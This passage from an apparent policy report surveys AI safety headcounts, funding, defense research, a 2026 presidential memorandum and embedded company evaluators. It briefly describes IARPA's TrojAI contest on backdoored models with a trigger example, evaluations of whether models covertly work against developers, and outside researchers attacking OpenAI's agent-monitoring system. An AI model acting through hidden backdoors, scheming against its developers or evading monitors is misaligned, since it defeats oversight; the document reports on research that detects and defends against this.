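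Other estimates are higher. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) illustrated how few people work on safety at the leading companies by writing that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats 300 or more, at least three times as many people as McAleese found at four companies. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, according to *Safety Research & Resources*. These figures differ mostly because they are based on different definitions of a safety researcher.

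The government row is out of date. McAleese put Britain's AI Security Institute at 50 technical staff in 2025, but by March 2026 it had more than 100. The agencies in the empty last row employ and fund people who work on AI reliability but don't call it AI safety, so the list misses them.

### Funding

Nobody publishes an annual total for AI safety funding, and the figures that exist cover different things.

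| Source | Known amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | About $71 million | Commitments to the evaluator METR in six months of 2026 |
| Philanthropy | About $40 million | Planned spending on one 2025 call for technical research by Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest charitable funder |
| Companies | No published total | – |
| Civilian agencies | Roughly $80 million a year | Britain's AI Security Institute |
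| Civilian agencies | $10 million a year | The American testing center |
| Defense and intelligence | No separate total | – |

In half a year, the nonprofit METR raised about seven times the American center's annual budget, though donors may pay that money over several years. The fundraising figure comes from METR's *Updates*.

The number of researchers gives a rough estimate of total spending. If a technical researcher costs $300,000 a year, including salary, computing and office space, McAleese's 600 people cost about $180 million a year, and 3,000 would cost $900 million. The cost per person is a guess and is probably too low for the companies, where one large experiment can use more computing than a university group can afford in a year.

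Defense budgets are far larger than funding for technical AI safety. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. If 1% of that went to making the systems reliable, the $134 million would equal about three-quarters of the lower estimate for the whole technical safety field. The budget doesn't show how much actually went to reliability. A modest shift in military spending could greatly expand research on AI reliability, or draw many of its researchers away from civilian work.

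### Defense and intelligence research on reliability

Some older defense programs have been surprisingly open. DARPA ran a program on attacks that fool a model with altered inputs, such as a printed pattern that makes a camera misidentify an object. The program's contractors released their testing software for anyone to use. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a program called TrojAI on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. IARPA's example was a road sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign with a sticky note on it for a speed limit sign.

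TrojAI worked as a contest. Testers trained many models and planted backdoors in some. Research teams then wrote software to estimate the probability that a given model contained a backdoor. NIST scored this software on models the teams had not seen, posted the results on a public leaderboard, and released sets of models for others to study. A doctoral student without a clearance can still download these models. The methods are also useful for alignment research.

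| Program | Subject | What it publishes | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's robustness and assurance programs | Deceptive inputs, and machines that keep learning after deployment | Papers and free software; less about weaknesses in particular weapons | Companies and universities, including foreign ones that meet security and export rules |
| IARPA's TrojAI | Backdoors in trained models | Models, scores and papers | Funded research teams; outsiders can use the released models |
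| NSA's AI Security Center | Protecting AI systems from theft and attack | General guidance, often written with allied agencies | Cleared US citizens as staff; companies as partners |
| UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research | AI and cyber threats to national security | University papers; intelligence work stays secret | Universities, companies and government bodies, including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |

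Britain announced its laboratory in November 2024 with £8.22 million of government money, a small sum compared with the AI Security Institute's budget. The laboratory's partners include the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford.

The DARPA and IARPA work counts as civilian safety work to the extent that universities did it openly. It probably added to the total, since few civilian funders were paying for research on backdoors in 2019. But both agencies chose problems that involved an attacker, so researchers who wanted to study why models flatter users had less reason to apply.

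### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on June 5, 2026, three days after his executive order on frontier models. It governs the AI systems that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves, and it requires every system they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robust systems must keep working outside the conditions they were built for, and officials must be able to monitor and correct a controllable system. The memorandum defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" toward a given set of objectives.

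That last definition is close to alignment. The Congressional Research Service describes the executive order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, toward protecting AI from outside attack. The memorandum partly departs from that shift, because showing that a model is steerable requires an agency to test how it behaves when nobody is attacking it, as well as keep hackers out. Whether a model is steerable is a separate question from whose objectives it should pursue, which here are the government's.

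Agencies must also prioritize research on these four properties, which could bring a large amount of new funding. But this requirement depends on "the availability of appropriations", and the memorandum provides no money. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so outside researchers may see only some of them.

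The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts this with President Biden's approach, which sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing. It argues that the new policy brings testing inside the security agencies and makes assurance a contract term. That is true of the systems those agencies buy, and the new memorandum rescinds a Biden memorandum that gave NIST's institute a leading role in voluntary testing. But the civilian center has kept testing models under its own agreements, so for now there are two sets of testers. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that the new memorandum keeps the old one's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops its layers of review before deployment. Less review could mean less work for all testers, unless the new contract terms create enough work to replace it.

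The memorandum also uses "assurance" in a second sense, which has little to do with a model's behavior. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or change it without the government's approval. This requirement is probably a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a model the military is already using, the need for approval could delay the fix.

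### Who can take a security job

The memorandum tells agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI specialists. It also orders work on a "Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who would help with AI security problems. Trump's executive order calls for more ways to hire cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, which brings technologists into federal service. No public figures show how many AI safety researchers have taken such jobs or where they worked before.

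Citizenship requirements limit how many AI safety researchers could do classified or federal government work. US security clearances normally require citizenship, with rare and narrow exceptions, and so do most federal civil service jobs. AI research in America depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank project that traced authors at a leading AI conference, found that only 37% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States. Where someone studied is a poor guide to citizenship, because many immigrants naturalize, and nobody has published a comparable figure for AI safety.

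These rules stop security agencies from hiring foreign researchers away from civilian employers, but they concentrate the losses among researchers who are eligible for a clearance. If half of 600 researchers were eligible and the agencies hired 60, the field would lose 10% of its researchers and the eligible group would lose 20%, so projects that rely on citizens would lose far more than the average. The rules also prevent the foreign researchers who stay from seeing the classified benchmarks or checking whether the tests are any good.

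McAleese estimated that the technical AI safety field grows by 21% a year, or about 125 people. At that rate, it would replace sixty people in about six months. Replacing their experience would take longer, since new entrants are mostly junior and a testing team needs people who know how evaluations go wrong. Members of the Strategic Reserve would keep their civilian jobs, but any time they spent on secret work would reduce their time for civilian research.

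Federal pay makes it less likely that researchers will rush into government. The ordinary federal scale stops just under $200,000, while the leading AI companies often advertise research jobs at well over $300,000. Special pay authorities can narrow that gap but are unlikely to close it. Goolsbee found that defense money raised scientists' wages, but in AI the highest bidders are companies, so a researcher who leaves a university group in 2026 has probably gone to one.

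It is harder to tell whether funders have changed their priorities, because no survey of them exists. Leicht suspected that many groups were reframing their work in security terms, and one can't tell from grant titles alone whether a project is new or just renamed. The British institute's largest grant program, the Alignment Project, pays for alignment research rather than work on misuse. METR's donors are paying for studies of autonomous AI, company safeguards and AI incidents, all outside the security agencies. Myers's work on NIH suggests that modest security grants would mostly attract people already close to the subject.

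### Evaluators inside the companies

The fastest growth outside government has come from AI companies, which have begun letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

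OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject and terms.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove fixed categories of information |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions; remarks by employees need confirmation |
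| OpenAI: METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only internally |

Critics have compared these terms with a promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access isn't comparable. Its pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, and Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing and workspace. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety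 research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for such evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo's arrangement is the most substantial of the four, with six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an OpenAI employee tells the team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo saying that OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. He welcomes the program but thinks Goodfire's part looks more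 like contract work than assessment, which seems fair since its main readers are OpenAI's own staff.

METR's first results show the value and limits of this access. Anthropic had concluded that its models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk from automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed about the risk but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, yet it published this disagreement on a point that outsiders could hardly have assessed. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", leaving readers with the conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence they couldn't see.

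METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fewer such problems. Apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The October subject, how fast Anthropic can build new models, was more sensitive, and that may explain the difference better than the depth of access does.

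Anthropic described its October redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, though it could also be framed in terms of the race with China. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. So commercial secrecy would limit this kind of testing even if security agencies had no interest in AI.

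### Can they replace public testing?

In some respects the embedded evaluators do better than a government tester could. Public institutes have mostly examined finished or nearly finished models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside a company long before its release, when the danger depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. In October, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that they had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses.

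Evaluators outside government have also published more than the American center recently. METR released at least six assessments of leading companies' models, monitoring or risk reports between June 26 and November 5, 2026, while the center was under orders not to publish any during that period.

But all of this depends on the companies' consent. They choose the evaluators, set the scope and can decline to renew a pilot. American government testing is voluntary too, so the center has little more power than the evaluators to insist on a test, but a company can't replace the center with a more lenient one. The evaluators also can't easily cover everything the center does. They don't have the classified knowledge needed to judge some nuclear or biological risks, and the embedded programs at Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover models from xAI, Microsoft or DeepSeek, which the public also uses. None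 of the five assignments is about discrimination, the subject that both governments dropped.

Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and skilled evaluators matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outside researchers cannot repeat an assessment whose main evidence is redacted. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

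The supply of evaluators is a further limit. Apollo has six people at OpenAI, equal to nearly a third of the 19 staff McAleese counted at Apollo in 2025. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Under such a rule, a team of six at each of five companies would take 30 people, and METR had 31 in 2025. METR has presumably grown since, and its $71 million will pay for more hiring, but it will compete for the same few hundred people with the companies it assesses and the government's testers.
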